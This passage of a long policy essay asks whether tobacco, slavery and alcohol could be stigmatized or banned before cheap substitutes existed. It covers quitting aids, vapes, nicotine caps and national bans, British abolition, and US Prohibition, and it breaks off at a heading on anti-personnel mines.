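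Eastern Europe had a quitting medicine much earlier. According to *Cytisine*, a review of the drug, Bulgaria sold cytisine tablets to smokers from the 1960s, and their use spread through the region. Yet the anti-smoking movement that worried the tobacco companies grew in countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, where doctors could not prescribe cytisine.

In Britain, dependence on cigarettes seems to have held back legislation more than it held back disapproval of smoking. The Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962, when most British men smoked. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of that report, says that governments relied on health education instead of stricter controls, and that politicians worried about what voters would think of official advice on their habits. The amount of anti-smoking material grew considerably during the 1960s, according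 to *Superman vs. Nick O'Teen*, a history of British campaigns aimed at children.

### How most former smokers quit

Chapman and MacKenzie estimate that between two-thirds and three-quarters of former smokers stopped without medicine, counseling or any other formal help. In 1986 the American Cancer Society put the figure at more than 90% of the 37 million Americans who had quit since 1964. In a large British study from the 1980s, which could not include people who had tried to quit and failed, 53% of former smokers said that stopping was "not at all difficult".

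Unaided quitting has since become less common in some countries, mainly because of vapes. In England 40.8% of recent attempts to quit in 2023 and 2024 were unaided, and smokers used vapes in almost as many, according to Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Popular Smoking Cessation Aids in England*. A Canadian survey, *Use of nicotine vaping products during an attempt to quit smoking*, found that 37.4% of those who had tried to quit used no help. In six Chinese cities the figure was about 90%, according to *Is unassisted smoking cessation choice and success associated with high mental stress?*

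Most attempts to quit smoking fail, with or without help. *An Ethical Framework for Tobacco Control Policy* (van der Eijk, 2015) puts the success rate of unaided attempts at 3 to 7%. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that about two-thirds of smokers in the United States wanted to quit in 2022 and 53.3% tried, but 8.8% succeeded. Yet people try again after they fail, and by 2021 nearly two-thirds of American adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency.

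People who quit smoking without aids often devise their own methods. Marathia, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking willpower in unassisted smoking cessation*, interviewed 32 people in Scotland who had quit by themselves. On average they had used seven techniques, such as avoiding places where they used to smoke, finding something else to do and asking friends for support. Simply refusing a cigarette made up 1% of what they described. The study had no comparison group of people who failed to quit, so it can't show which techniques worked.

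Abstinence was the main alternative to smoking while the stigma formed. It is cheaper than any substitute product, since a smoker who quits saves the price of every pack, but it brings weeks of craving and often several failed attempts. The need for cigarettes weakens after a smoker quits, because much of what a cigarette gives a regular smoker is relief from the craving that earlier cigarettes caused. The need for electricity does not weaken in this way, since a household without it still needs light a year later.

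If abstinence counted as a substitute, the strict reading would hold, but it would rule out almost nothing, because people can abstain from almost anything if they are willing to suffer enough. People can condemn a product even when the only widely available alternative is to go without it, as they did with cigarettes.

### What nicotine replacement adds

Nicotine replacement helps people quit. The best evidence comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical trials. *Nicotine replacement therapy versus control for smoking cessation* (2018) combined 133 trials with 64,640 participants, most of whom had smoked at least 15 cigarettes a day. After six months or more, people given gum, patches or a similar product were 55% more likely to have quit than people given a placebo or nothing. The increase was 49% for gum and 64% for patches. A later Cochrane review, *Different doses,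 durations and modes of delivery of nicotine replacement therapy*, found that combining a patch with a faster-acting product, such as gum, raised the quit rate by 27% compared with using one product.

Nicotine replacement raises the success rate by 55%, but the gain is small because few smokers succeed without help. If 5 in 100 would succeed unaided, about 8 would succeed with nicotine replacement. The small gain also explains how an aid can work while most former smokers never used it. Suppose 900 smokers try to quit unaided and 45 succeed, while 100 use gum and 8 succeed. Gum has the higher success rate, but 85% of those who quit did not use it.

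The benefit may be smaller still outside trials. Chapman and MacKenzie point out that trial participants receive free products and regular attention, and many can guess whether they have the real patch. They reviewed the evidence and found no lasting effect of nicotine replacement on smoking in the population. American cigarette consumption dipped modestly after the patch arrived in 1992, but putting patches and gum on open sale in 1996 had no significant effect. In Australia between 1995 and 2006, prices and television campaigns measurably affected smoking, while sales of nicotine replacement didn't. They admit such studies might miss a small effect.

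Jackson and colleagues' data from England partly support this. Smokers who bought nicotine replacement in a shop were no more likely to quit than similar smokers who didn't, while those who got it on prescription had 33% higher odds of quitting. People who used no aid had lower odds than those who used one, largely because vapes worked well. These comparisons are less reliable than trials because smokers who expect to struggle are more likely to look for help.

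Nicotine gum and patches are weak evidence that cheap substitutes make it possible to stigmatize an industry. They arrived when smoking was already declining and disreputable, and they didn't clearly speed up the decline.

### Substitutes that failed or misled

British companies tried to sell a substitute before nicotine gum was available. In 1977 they launched cigarettes in which a material made from wood pulp replaced part of the tobacco. The Health Education Council, a government-funded body, told smokers that switching was hardly safer than carrying on. The new brands sold badly and soon disappeared. Smoking in Britain kept falling, from about 40% of adults in 1978 to 35% in 1982, helped by a steep rise in tobacco tax. Critics of smoking treated the new cigarettes as a distraction from quitting, though they would have had some reason to welcome them if they had needed a substitute to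 make their case.

"Light" cigarettes were much more successful and did more damage. Companies put tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke, so a testing machine that took identical puffs from every brand recorded less tar and nicotine. Smokers who wanted their usual dose of nicotine took bigger or more frequent puffs, or covered the holes with their fingers, and so inhaled about as much tar as before.

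In the threshold model, a false substitute reduces H, the harm that smokers think they are doing, without reducing the real harm. Someone frightened by the news about lung cancer could switch brands and feel less need to quit. As in the meat experiments, an apparent solution could weaken the case against an industry, and here the industry itself sold it. In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had falsely promoted low-tar cigarettes as less harmful in order to keep people smoking. Congress banned words such as "light" on packs in 2009. It is uncertain how many people would otherwise have quit, because smokers who chose light brands may have differed from those who didn't.

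Light cigarettes also made health officials suspicious of safer products in general. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* notes that in 1964 experts encouraged cigarette smokers to switch to pipes and cigars. By 1987 American packs of smokeless tobacco had to carry a warning that it was "not a safe alternative to cigarettes", which was true but left out how much less dangerous smokeless tobacco was. The article suggests that this change may have been a backlash against the industry's deception. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a 2006 article in favor of safer products, argues that smokers still had only two choices, "quit or die", because labels limited the use of nicotine replacement to 10 to 12 weeks.

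### Whether it is fair to stigmatize people who lack help

Smoking became stigmatized before smokers had much help quitting, but that doesn't show the stigma was right. In a 2008 article on stigma and public health, the ethicist Ronald Bayer argued that health officials should weigh the harm stigma does against the disease it prevents, rather than rule out using it. He and Jennifer Stuber had earlier distinguished rules about where people may smoke from measures that deny smokers jobs, insurance or homes.

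A stricter position is that society may stigmatize smokers only if it offers them help. The argument is that stigma hurts people, that hurting people to change their behavior is fair only if they can change it, and that many addicted smokers can't do so alone. Article 14 of the tobacco control treaty requires governments to promote quitting and provide adequate treatment for tobacco dependence, but the treaty doesn't make treatment a condition of its other measures. A government with no clinics must still warn people about smoking.

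The obvious objection to the argument's last step is that millions of smokers have escaped the stigma by quitting without treatment, so a lack of treatment did not trap them. Van der Eijk partly answers this by arguing that addiction undermines people's control over their behavior without eliminating it. A smoker who quits after several failed attempts always had some control, but would still have been better off with help.

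Researchers disagree about whether today's smokers find it harder to quit than earlier smokers did. Van der Eijk notes that in countries where smoking has declined, it is increasingly concentrated among poor people, some racial minorities and people with mental illness, possibly because they are more severely addicted. Chapman and MacKenzie reject that explanation, citing a study of the 50 American states which found that where fewer people smoked, the remaining smokers smoked fewer cigarettes a day and were less likely to light one within half an hour of waking. Both findings could be true if poverty and illness make quitting harder even for less addicted smokers. In that case these smokers have a strong claim to help, though not necessarily to nicotine gum.

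Governments can also offer help that few people use or can get. VanFrank and colleagues found that 38.3% of Americans who had tried to quit used counseling or medicine, but only 20.4% of those without health insurance did. In 2022 only 20 states provided comprehensive, barrier-free coverage of quitting treatment through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. In Australia, where every cigarette pack carried a helpline number, Chapman and MacKenzie report that 3.6% of smokers called it in a year. The condition would therefore protect very few smokers if a printed phone number were enough to meet it.

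Stigma can also make help harder to use. *Decreasing Smoking but Increasing Stigma?* (Riley, Ulrich and colleagues, 2017) reports that the stigma on people with lung cancer can lead them to put off seeing a doctor. Patients who never smoked face this stigma too, and quitting aids can't free them from it. The paper also cites a 2010 commentary by Kirsten Bell and others, who criticized campaigns that make smoking seem abnormal as demoralizing and a further burden on disadvantaged smokers. If that is correct, offering help doesn't settle whether stigmatizing smoking is justified, because the campaigns drive away some of the people the help is for.

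The strongest reason not to make help a precondition is the number of lives at stake. Riley and colleagues describe an American campaign, *Tips From Former Smokers*, in which people with smoking-related diseases told their stories. Its evaluators credited it with 1.64 million attempts to quit, and expected 100,000 of those smokers to stay off cigarettes. A poor country that postponed such advertisements until it could afford clinics would let some smokers die for the sake of fairness to others. It seems more reasonable for governments to treat help as something they owe smokers during a campaign, and to avoid messages whose main effect is shame.

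### Smokers and cigarette companies

Quitting aids affect smokers and tobacco companies differently. When the Surgeon General called nicotine addictive in 1988, smokers gained an excuse for not quitting, and the companies could no longer say so easily that their customers smoked by free choice. In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies still told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, but internal documents leaked that year showed that one company had privately concluded three decades earlier that it was.

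Better quitting aids make the stigma on smokers fairer, but they may also make it harsher. If patches are free and effective, onlookers may decide that anyone who still smokes isn't trying. Better aids don't change the case against the tobacco companies, which rests on what they knew and concealed.

Disapproval of smoking was widespread by 1984, but some of the clearest signs of stigma on the industry came later. Some American charities refused Philip Morris's grants in the 1990s, and by 2008, 17 Australian universities had explicit policies against taking tobacco money. Gum and patches were already on sale, so the order of events alone can't rule out the strict reading for the companies. But the charities and universities didn't need cigarettes and could look for money elsewhere, so their decisions make more sense as a response to the companies' conduct than to a new way of quitting.

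A campaign can choose between these targets. Riley and colleagues recommend that health campaigns draw attention to the industry's predatory marketing, partly to take blame off patients. Such a campaign can begin before a substitute is available, as can a demand that oil companies stop misleading the public.

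## Vapes and other nicotine alternatives in plans to end cigarette sales

Gum and patches give smokers nicotine slowly but don't replace the rest of the habit. Vapes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapor that people inhale, so they also reproduce the puff, the feeling in the throat and the social side of smoking. The first modern vape went on sale in 2003, decades after smoking began to lose social approval, so vapes can't have started the stigma. They might still help governments turn that stigma into law. Several governments have tried or planned to end the sale of ordinary cigarettes, and they differed in what they expected smokers to use instead.

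### How far vapes and snus replace cigarettes

Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, recruited 886 smokers at Britain's free stop-smoking services. Half received a nicotine replacement product of their choice for up to three months. The other half received a vape starter pack and bought their own liquid after that. Both groups had weekly counseling for at least four weeks. A year later, breath tests confirmed that 18.0% of the vape group and 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group had stopped smoking. The starter pack cost about £20 to £30, while three months of a single nicotine replacement product cost the health service about £120.

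Among people who had quit smoking, 80% of those in the vape group were still vaping after a year, while 9% of those in the nicotine replacement group were still using their product. Most people who quit with vapes had replaced cigarettes with them, whereas most who quit with gum or patches used them temporarily before giving up nicotine.

The latest Cochrane review, *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues, 2025), also found that vapes work better than nicotine replacement. Across nine trials with 2,703 participants, people given nicotine vapes were about 50% more likely to quit. About 9 in 100 would quit with vapes, compared with 6 in 100 with nicotine replacement. The reviewers found no evidence of serious harm, but they want longer and larger trials before they judge safety.

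Nicotine may not be the main reason vapes help people stop smoking. In *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, 23.6% of people given nicotine vapes had not smoked in the week before the one-year check, compared with 19.7% of those given nicotine-free vapes and 9.9% of those who only had counseling. The difference between the two vape groups could be due to chance. Fewer than 4% of any group had stayed off cigarettes the whole time.

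Vapes replace cigarettes for more smokers than patches do, but most smokers who try a vape go back to cigarettes. These trials took place while cigarettes were still widely sold, so they don't show how many smokers would settle for a vape if cigarettes were no longer sold.

Snus, a moist tobacco that users place under the lip, has a much longer record. *Tobacco harm reduction*, an online chapter with the same title as the 2006 article on "quit or die", presents Sweden as proof that smokers will switch. In 2017, 5% of Swedish adults smoked daily, compared with an average of 24% in the European Union, where no other country allows the sale of snus. Tobacco-related deaths among Swedish men were 152 per 100,000, less than a third of the European average of 467. The chapter comes from the Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction, an advocacy project that has relied on grants from a foundation funded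 by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International, but the figures come from the European Commission and the World Health Organization (WHO).

Sweden's history also complicates the idea that the substitute comes first. Swedes had used snus for some 200 years before cigarettes displaced it in the early 20th century. Snus began to recover in the 1960s and overtook cigarettes in 1996. Because this cheap alternative had been on sale throughout, its arrival can't explain when smokers began to leave cigarettes. News that smoking caused cancer is a more likely reason, and smokers could then switch to snus. Sweden also taxed cigarettes and restricted where people could smoke, so snus doesn't fully explain the country's low smoking rate.

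A substitute can reduce a product's sales without any stigma, as happened in Japan. Tobacco companies began selling devices there in 2014 that heat tobacco without burning it, and cigarette sales then fell by a third, according to the same chapter. Japan was not especially hostile to smoking, and its government is the largest shareholder in the country's main tobacco company. Smokers switched because they preferred the new product.

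### The American plan to cap nicotine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, has published the most detailed plan that relies on a substitute. Its *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025) proposed a limit of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco, about 4% of the average in leading brands. Cigarettes would stay on sale but would hardly be addictive. Smokers could not get around the limit by puffing harder, as they did with "light" cigarettes, because the tobacco would contain so little nicotine.

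The cap would apply to cigarettes, rolling tobacco, pipe tobacco and most cigars, because the FDA expected smokers to move to any similar burned product left uncapped. The FDA exempted vapes, heated tobacco and smokeless tobacco because people who switched to these might stay addicted to nicotine but would avoid most of the toxic chemicals that burning tobacco produces.

To predict what smokers would do, the FDA questioned eight experts in 2015 and seven of them again in 2018, telling them to assume that vapes and smokeless tobacco would be exempt. Their median estimate for switching from cigarettes to exempt products in the first year rose from 41% in 2015 to 56% in 2018. The FDA used these estimates in a model that counts anyone who gives up cigarettes as having quit smoking, including people who switch to vapes.

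The model projects that 12.9 million more Americans would quit smoking within a year of the cap, and 19.5 million within five years. It projects 1.8 million fewer tobacco deaths by 2060 and 4.3 million fewer by 2100. The first-year figure is very uncertain, ranging from 0.8 million to 24.8 million. The low end mostly reflects two experts who expected fewer smokers to quit.

The FDA also assumed in its model that vapes are as dangerous as smokeless tobacco, which carries about 12% of the extra risk of death from smoking. Raising that risk to 20% barely changes the number of deaths avoided. An illegal market would matter more at first. If 21% of smokers bought smuggled cigarettes of normal strength, which the FDA considers highly unlikely, the first-year figure would fall from 12.9 million to 9.9 million.

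None of the FDA's alternative scenarios takes vapes off the market, so its model can't show how much less effective the cap would be without them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025), the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the American Lung Association, which support the cap, asked the FDA to limit nicotine in vapes and pouches too, so that smokers could not maintain their addiction with other products. The FDA wants to end smoking, but these groups also want to end nicotine addiction, and a smoker who switches to vapes meets only the first goal.

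The nicotine cap has made little progress. The FDA announced the idea in 2017 and dropped it from its agenda in 2019, as Fortune (2019) reported. President Biden's administration revived it and published the proposal four days before he left office. President Trump's administration formally withdrew a separate ban on menthol cigarettes in its first days, according to Medical Economics' *Trump administration nixes proposal to ban menthol cigarettes*. In September 2025, the administration left the nicotine cap off its list of planned rules without saying whether it would drop the cap for good.

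Meanwhile the administration has made the substitutes easier to sell. In May 2026 the FDA said companies could sell some vapes and nicotine pouches (small bags that release nicotine in the mouth) before it had finished reviewing them. In September the FDA (2026) announced that it would reconsider its rule for approving new products. If better substitutes make restrictions easier to pass, the cap should have made progress as vapes improved. Instead the government is expanding access to substitutes and neglecting the cap, which suits companies that sell both cigarettes and substitutes.

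### New Zealand and Britain

In December 2022 New Zealand passed the strictest smoking law of any democracy at the time. It would have cut nicotine in cigarettes to a very low level, reduced the number of shops selling them from about 6,000 to 600 and permanently banned selling them to anyone born after 2008. Vapes stayed legal, and the government had already encouraged smokers to switch to them. By then more New Zealanders vaped daily than smoked daily.

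After the next election, a new coalition repealed the law in February 2024, before its main measures took effect. The finance minister had said that revenue from continued tobacco sales would help pay for tax cuts. Smokers had an alternative, but the treasury had no ready replacement for cigarette tax revenue, just as a solar farm doesn't replace a state's coal revenue. The repeal is evidence that a law may not last even when customers have a good substitute.

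Britain has endorsed vapes more openly than almost any other country. In 2019 the government set a goal of ending smoking in England by 2030, and it expected some smokers to quit by switching to vapes and other less harmful products. It later offered free vape starter kits to smokers. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill, as introduced in November 2024, bans the sale of tobacco to anyone born after 2008. It also bans advertising for vapes and lets ministers restrict their flavors and packaging.

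A generational ban like this one needs a substitute less than the American cap does, because it takes nothing from people who already smoke. A 15-year-old who has never smoked loses little by never being able to buy cigarettes legally, so in the threshold model V is low and a modest concern about harm is enough. Vapes matter more for existing smokers, whom the ban alone would leave smoking for the rest of their lives. The bill therefore tries both to keep young people from wanting cigarettes and to move adults to something else.

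### Bans that offered nothing instead

Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004. Buddhist teaching there had long treated tobacco as sinful, so disapproval of it predated the ban. The government let people import small amounts for their own use if they paid heavy duties, but it offered smokers no comparable product. In a national survey in 2014, about a quarter of adults still used tobacco, most of it smokeless. Some of it was imported legally and some was smuggled from India. In 2021 the government allowed sales again, partly because it feared that smugglers would bring in Covid-19.

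The ban is good evidence against the strict reading for two of the three stages, because disapproval arose and became law without a substitute. The evidence on the third stage, lasting, is less clear. The ban lasted almost 17 years, but a legal loophole and a black market relieved some of the pressure.

South Africa banned sales of both tobacco and vapes in March 2020 as part of its Covid-19 lockdown and lifted the ban in August. Researchers at the University of Cape Town surveyed smokers online in June. About 9% had quit, and 93% of those who still smoked had bought cigarettes during the ban, at prices that had more than tripled. Roughly 85% of all the smokers surveyed had therefore bought illegally, four times the share in the FDA's worst case. The survey was not a random sample, but sampling bias alone cannot explain so large a figure.

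South Africa's ban is a poor guide to what the cap would do. The country already had a large illegal trade, smokers had only days to prepare, and the ban covered vapes as well as cigarettes. American smokers would have two years' notice and could still buy vapes. South Africa's ban was also an emergency measure against a virus, so it is weak evidence about stigma. It does suggest that a law can collapse in practice when it removes a product and its substitute on the same day.

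### Tobacco companies as sellers of the substitute

A substitute can help a condemned industry if the industry sells it. By October 2026 the FDA had authorized 48 vaping products, 34 of them made by tobacco companies, according to *منظمة الـ FDA قد تسهّل قريبًا دخول منتجات فيب جديدة إلى السوق* (2026), from the Arabic-language trade site Vaping Post. Chapman points out in *Controlling tobacco supply and the endgame* that the three companies that dominate Australia's cigarette market have all invested heavily in vapes. Philip Morris International says it wants to completely replace cigarettes with smoke-free products.

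Selling vapes gives cigarette companies a new way to describe themselves. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA and the vape brand NJOY, went to court in September 2026 to challenge the FDA's approval rule. Altria (2026) complains that the FDA lacks information about the foreign manufacturers that supply the illegal market. Altria thus presents itself as the law-abiding supplier of a safer product and others as the wrongdoers. Illegally sold flavored vapes made up most of the $6 billion American vape market that year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *With commissioner under pressure, FDA opens door to flavored vapes*.

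DuPont also made money from the substitute for its own harmful product, but it wanted governments to restrict the old product so that customers would pay for the new one. The American cigarette makers Philip Morris USA and Reynolds American, by contrast, both opposed the nicotine cap, which would have pushed their customers toward vapes. They would apparently rather sell both products. Because they opposed a rule that would end smoking, they have a weak claim to be part of the solution.

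Tobacco companies still have access to politicians. Reynolds and Altria gave millions of dollars to political groups supporting President Trump, who had promised to "save" vaping, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Officials in the FDA's tobacco center learned of the May 2026 policy allowing these products the night before it was published. The policy could bring hundreds more products to market, according to Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice's *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (2026).

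It is hard to tell how much of this influence comes from vapes, since tobacco companies gave money to politicians long before they sold vapes. But vapes give officials a respectable reason to help the industry, because a politician who loosens the rules on vapes can talk about helping smokers quit instead of having to defend cigarettes. That argument does not always overcome opposition. Heidi Overton, Trump's nominee to run the FDA, supported the agency's approval of fruit-flavored vapes, and this was one of several reasons for the opposition that led Trump to withdraw her nomination in November 2026, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Trump Withdraws Overton’s FDA Commissioner Nomination* (2026).

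### Whether vapes make nicotine normal again

Tobacco control campaigners spent decades making smoking look abnormal, and critics fear that vapes will undo this. Chapman, one of the most prominent critics, argues that how a government lets shops sell a product affects how dangerous people think it is. In 1991, when tobacco advertising was still legal in Australia, a third of smokers there agreed that the government would have banned the advertising if smoking were really harmful. Chapman thinks that selling vapes in every corner shop before anyone knows their long-term risks would repeat the mistake governments made with cigarettes. In 2021 Australia required a doctor's prescription for nicotine vapes.

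American data do not support the worst fears about teenage vaping. The Associated Press reported in May 2026 that vaping among teenagers had fallen to its lowest level in more than ten years, after new state and federal restrictions. The restrictions may have contributed to the fall, so the figures don't show what would happen under looser rules. In Britain, a 2019 survey found that only 0.1% of 11- to 18-year-olds who had never smoked vaped more than once a week. Cheap disposable vapes later became popular with British teenagers, and the government banned them in 2025.

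Advocates of harm reduction, who want smokers to have safer ways to use nicotine, reply that stigma is the bigger danger. R Street Institute's *Widespread Anti-Smoker Stigma Is Harmful, as Well as Wrong* argues that contempt for smokers carries over to people who switch, and that governments often regulate safer products more harshly than cigarettes. If vaping costs as much as smoking and meets the same disapproval, smokers have less reason to switch. In the threshold model, stigma would then lower q, because respectability is part of what a smoker gains by switching, and so a campaign could weaken the substitute it needs.

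Filter's *Are People Who Smoke Sick?*, by John Oyston, a retired Canadian anesthesiologist, objects to treating vapes as medicine. He argues that many smokers don't think they are ill and dislike clinics, so vapes will reach far more of them if sold openly than by prescription. By 2023, 2.7 million people in Britain had switched completely from cigarettes to vapes. Chapman and Oyston disagree more about where to sell vapes than about whether they help individual smokers. Selling vapes in shops makes nicotine look like an ordinary purchase, while requiring a prescription keeps it looking like a drug for addicts.

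Britain's Royal College of Physicians accepts vapes as a way to quit smoking, while the WHO and the European Respiratory Society reject them, according to *Warning and informative messages on e-cigarette package leaflets*, a Belgian policy study. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to ban cigarettes only once a substitute exists, because the people who would enforce that condition don't agree that it has been met.

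Industry funding is a reason for caution about the harm-reduction side. The foundation that publishes Filter has received grants from tobacco and vape companies, and Chapman says that industry money also supports small vaping groups in Australia that present themselves as independent. R Street's article names no funder. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and the best evidence that vapes help smokers quit, the Cochrane review, was funded by the charity Cancer Research UK.

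## Industries and weapons stigmatized without a cheap substitute

Bhutan's ban on tobacco sales counts against the strict reading that an industry can't be stigmatized without a cheap substitute, but Bhutan is a small country. The British campaign against slavery is a harder test of that reading. When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, Britain's trade with its West Indian slave colonies was worth more than all its other imperial trade combined. Campaigners for American Prohibition and for the ban on anti-personnel mines also won laws without a close substitute, though the two laws fared very differently.

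### Slavery and sugar

According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the 18th century, but hardly anyone campaigned against it before the 1780s. The historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* likewise says that people who learned about the slave trade were horrified but did nothing. The campaign grew quickly once it began. Petitions against the trade in 1791 and 1792 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost 20% of Britain's adult men. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed a law to free the slaves in 1833.

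No new source of sugar explains this change. Kaufmann and Pape attribute it mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who thought God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Many people saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of God's anger. John Wesley, who led the Methodists, had already written that if only slaves could farm the tropics, "it were better that all those islands should remain uncultivated forever".

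Using slave-grown produce may even have strengthened Britons' condemnation of slavery. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) argues that a sense of national complicity was crucial in moving Britons to sign petitions and give up such produce. Some people who used slave-grown sugar apparently felt more responsible because of it, whereas the strict reading predicts that they would look away.

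In the early 1790s more than 300,000 Britons boycotted West Indian sugar, according to *Fetishism and the Moral Marketplace*. Some stopped eating sugar, while others bought a more expensive substitute, sugar from the East Indies, as Rendell describes in *Slave Sugar and the Boycott of 1791*. The substitute was also less ethical than its buyers hoped, because the abolitionists who promoted it said little about slavery in India. These abolitionists kept hoping for large imports from the east until the early 1820s, according to Andrew James in *From Promise to Stagnation*. British sugar consumption still rose by 80% between 1785 and 1805 despite rising prices, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

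### Was slavery already in decline?

The historian Eric Williams offered the main economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that the West Indian colonies had been declining since the American War of Independence, with exhausted soil, indebted planters and a dependence on a protected British market that was holding back the rest of the economy. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote. If he was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and the case is not a good counterexample to the strict reading.

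Drescher (1977) argued in *Econocide* that public mobilization led Parliament to end the slave trade when British slavery was at the height of its potential. The trade figures support him. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807. In the 35 years after the ban, their sugar output fell by nearly 25%, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

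Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis discredited, and Ryden's *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) says that recent historians tend to reject it but that the controversy is lively. The New York Review of Books points out that Drescher and his supporters hadn't explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. That belief matters because politicians act on what they think an industry is worth. But some supporters of abolition expected to lose business, including 769 Sheffield cutlers who told Parliament in 1789 that they wanted the trade ended even though they would probably lose exports to Africa.

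Abolitionists had also suggested that free workers would produce sugar cheaply. Independent observers usually expected higher costs, and they were right. After emancipation, free workers refused plantation conditions, and planters brought in indentured laborers from Asia and Africa. Import duties kept out cheaper sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil, and this protection cost British consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Parliament then equalized the duties. Cuban and Brazilian planters produced much more sugar and bought more slaves, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa. Kaufmann and Pape say the dispute over sugar duties was the only time a rival mass movement defeated the abolitionists.

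Britain kept its navy off West Africa to catch slave ships, and in 1850 Parliament rejected a proposal to withdraw the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who found that members voted to keep them mainly out of principled opposition to the slave trade. About 5,000 Britons died suppressing the trade, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the total cost at 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years. More than four-fifths of that is lost business rather than spending, so the figure depends on guesses about how trade would otherwise have grown.

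The stigma on slave trading therefore lasted without a cheap substitute, but people stopped refusing to buy slave-grown sugar, in large part because of sugar prices.

### Paying the owners

The 1833 law gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the national budget according to a Treasury tweet quoted in AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans*. *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* (Anson and Bennett, 2022) describes the payment as part of the compromise that helped to secure abolition. The formerly enslaved people received nothing, and most had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

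Compensation can partly make up for the lack of a substitute. In the threshold model, an owner who values slave labor at 100, has no substitute and would pay 10 to reorganize the plantation loses 110 from abolition. A payment of 60 cuts that loss to 50. But compensation moves part of the loss to taxpayers instead of reducing the total, as a substitute would. Taxpayers therefore have to care enough about the harm to pay. In 1833 the government expected to need a 4% tax rise for ten years.

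Compensating slave owners also conflicted with stigmatizing slavery. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because it implied that people could be legitimate property. Parliament approved it largely because its upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against property rights. The payment may have helped the law pass, but it can't explain why people condemned slavery, since mass petitions had begun 45 years earlier.

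### Alcohol

The Committee of Fifty, a group of American reformers, wanted to draw workingmen away from saloons by offering them something else. The sociologist Royal Melendy visited Chicago saloons for the committee and reported his findings in *The Saloon in Chicago* (1900). In one working-class district he counted 163 saloons, of which 111 served free lunches and 139 provided newspapers. Saloons also hosted weddings and union meetings, helped men find work and had the only public toilets in large parts of the city. Melendy found that men whom the saloon had helped resented reformers who wanted to take it away without offering anything better.

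Temperance groups tried to offer substitutes for the saloon. *Grappling with the Monster*, a temperance book, describes cheap coffee houses where workingmen could eat lunch away from a bar. Three of Theodore Roosevelt's sons later led a movement to revive the coffee house, according to an old newspaper article reposted in gregandjim.ca's *Coffee Houses as Saloon Substitutes in Toronto* (2025). In New York, Bishop Potter and his friends opened the Subway Tavern, a respectable saloon that still sold alcohol. It failed after a year, and the next owner ran it as an ordinary bar. According to the modern introduction to Melendy's article, such efforts largely failed.

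In *Why Prohibition!*, Charles Stelzle, a minister who had once worked in a machine shop, explained that he did not believe anything could fully replace the saloon, because some of its worst features were also what attracted people. He thought coffee houses alone would satisfy only groups such as cabmen and teamsters, who wanted a hot drink on a cold night. A soft-drink parlor with billiard tables might succeed if the manager understood the customers. Cinemas were the saloon's strongest rivals, because a man could arrive in his work clothes and bring his family.

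He still wanted to ban the liquor trade, and he opposed compensating its owners. Paying them, he wrote, would be like paying a burglar for his tools. He also dismissed the loss of $300 million a year in federal liquor taxes, which he said would cost each American about three dollars to replace.

The Anti-Saloon League and its allies won local bans before they won a national one, so many voters already lived where nobody could legally sell alcohol. Many others didn't drink. Like non-smokers voting on smoking bans, both groups had little to lose. National Prohibition began in January 1920 and allowed soft drinks and "near beer" with less than 0.5% alcohol, but neither gave drinkers the effect they wanted.

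Prohibition reduced drinking at first. Problem drinking, deaths from cirrhosis and arrests for public drunkenness all fell in the early years, according to *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism*. But in 1921 *The Prohibition Issue*, an article for British readers, described home brewing, illegal stills and "outrageous prices" for dangerous spirits. It also noted that American candidates who supported Prohibition were still winning elections.

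Americans repealed Prohibition in 1933, and historians disagree about why. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* emphasizes resentment at the loss of personal freedom. *Alcohol as cultural asset*, a German article, attributes repeal to the Depression, which made a tax on legal alcohol attractive to the government. The lack of a substitute may have mattered in either case. Drinkers who were satisfied with soft drinks would have had less reason to feel unfree, and the government had no easy replacement for the revenue, as was also true of New Zealand's government when it dropped its smoking law.

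Some of the stigma remained after Prohibition ended. The public wanted to drink again, but many people still disapproved of saloons. When President Franklin Roosevelt announced the repeal, he asked the states not to let saloons return.

### Anti-personnel mines

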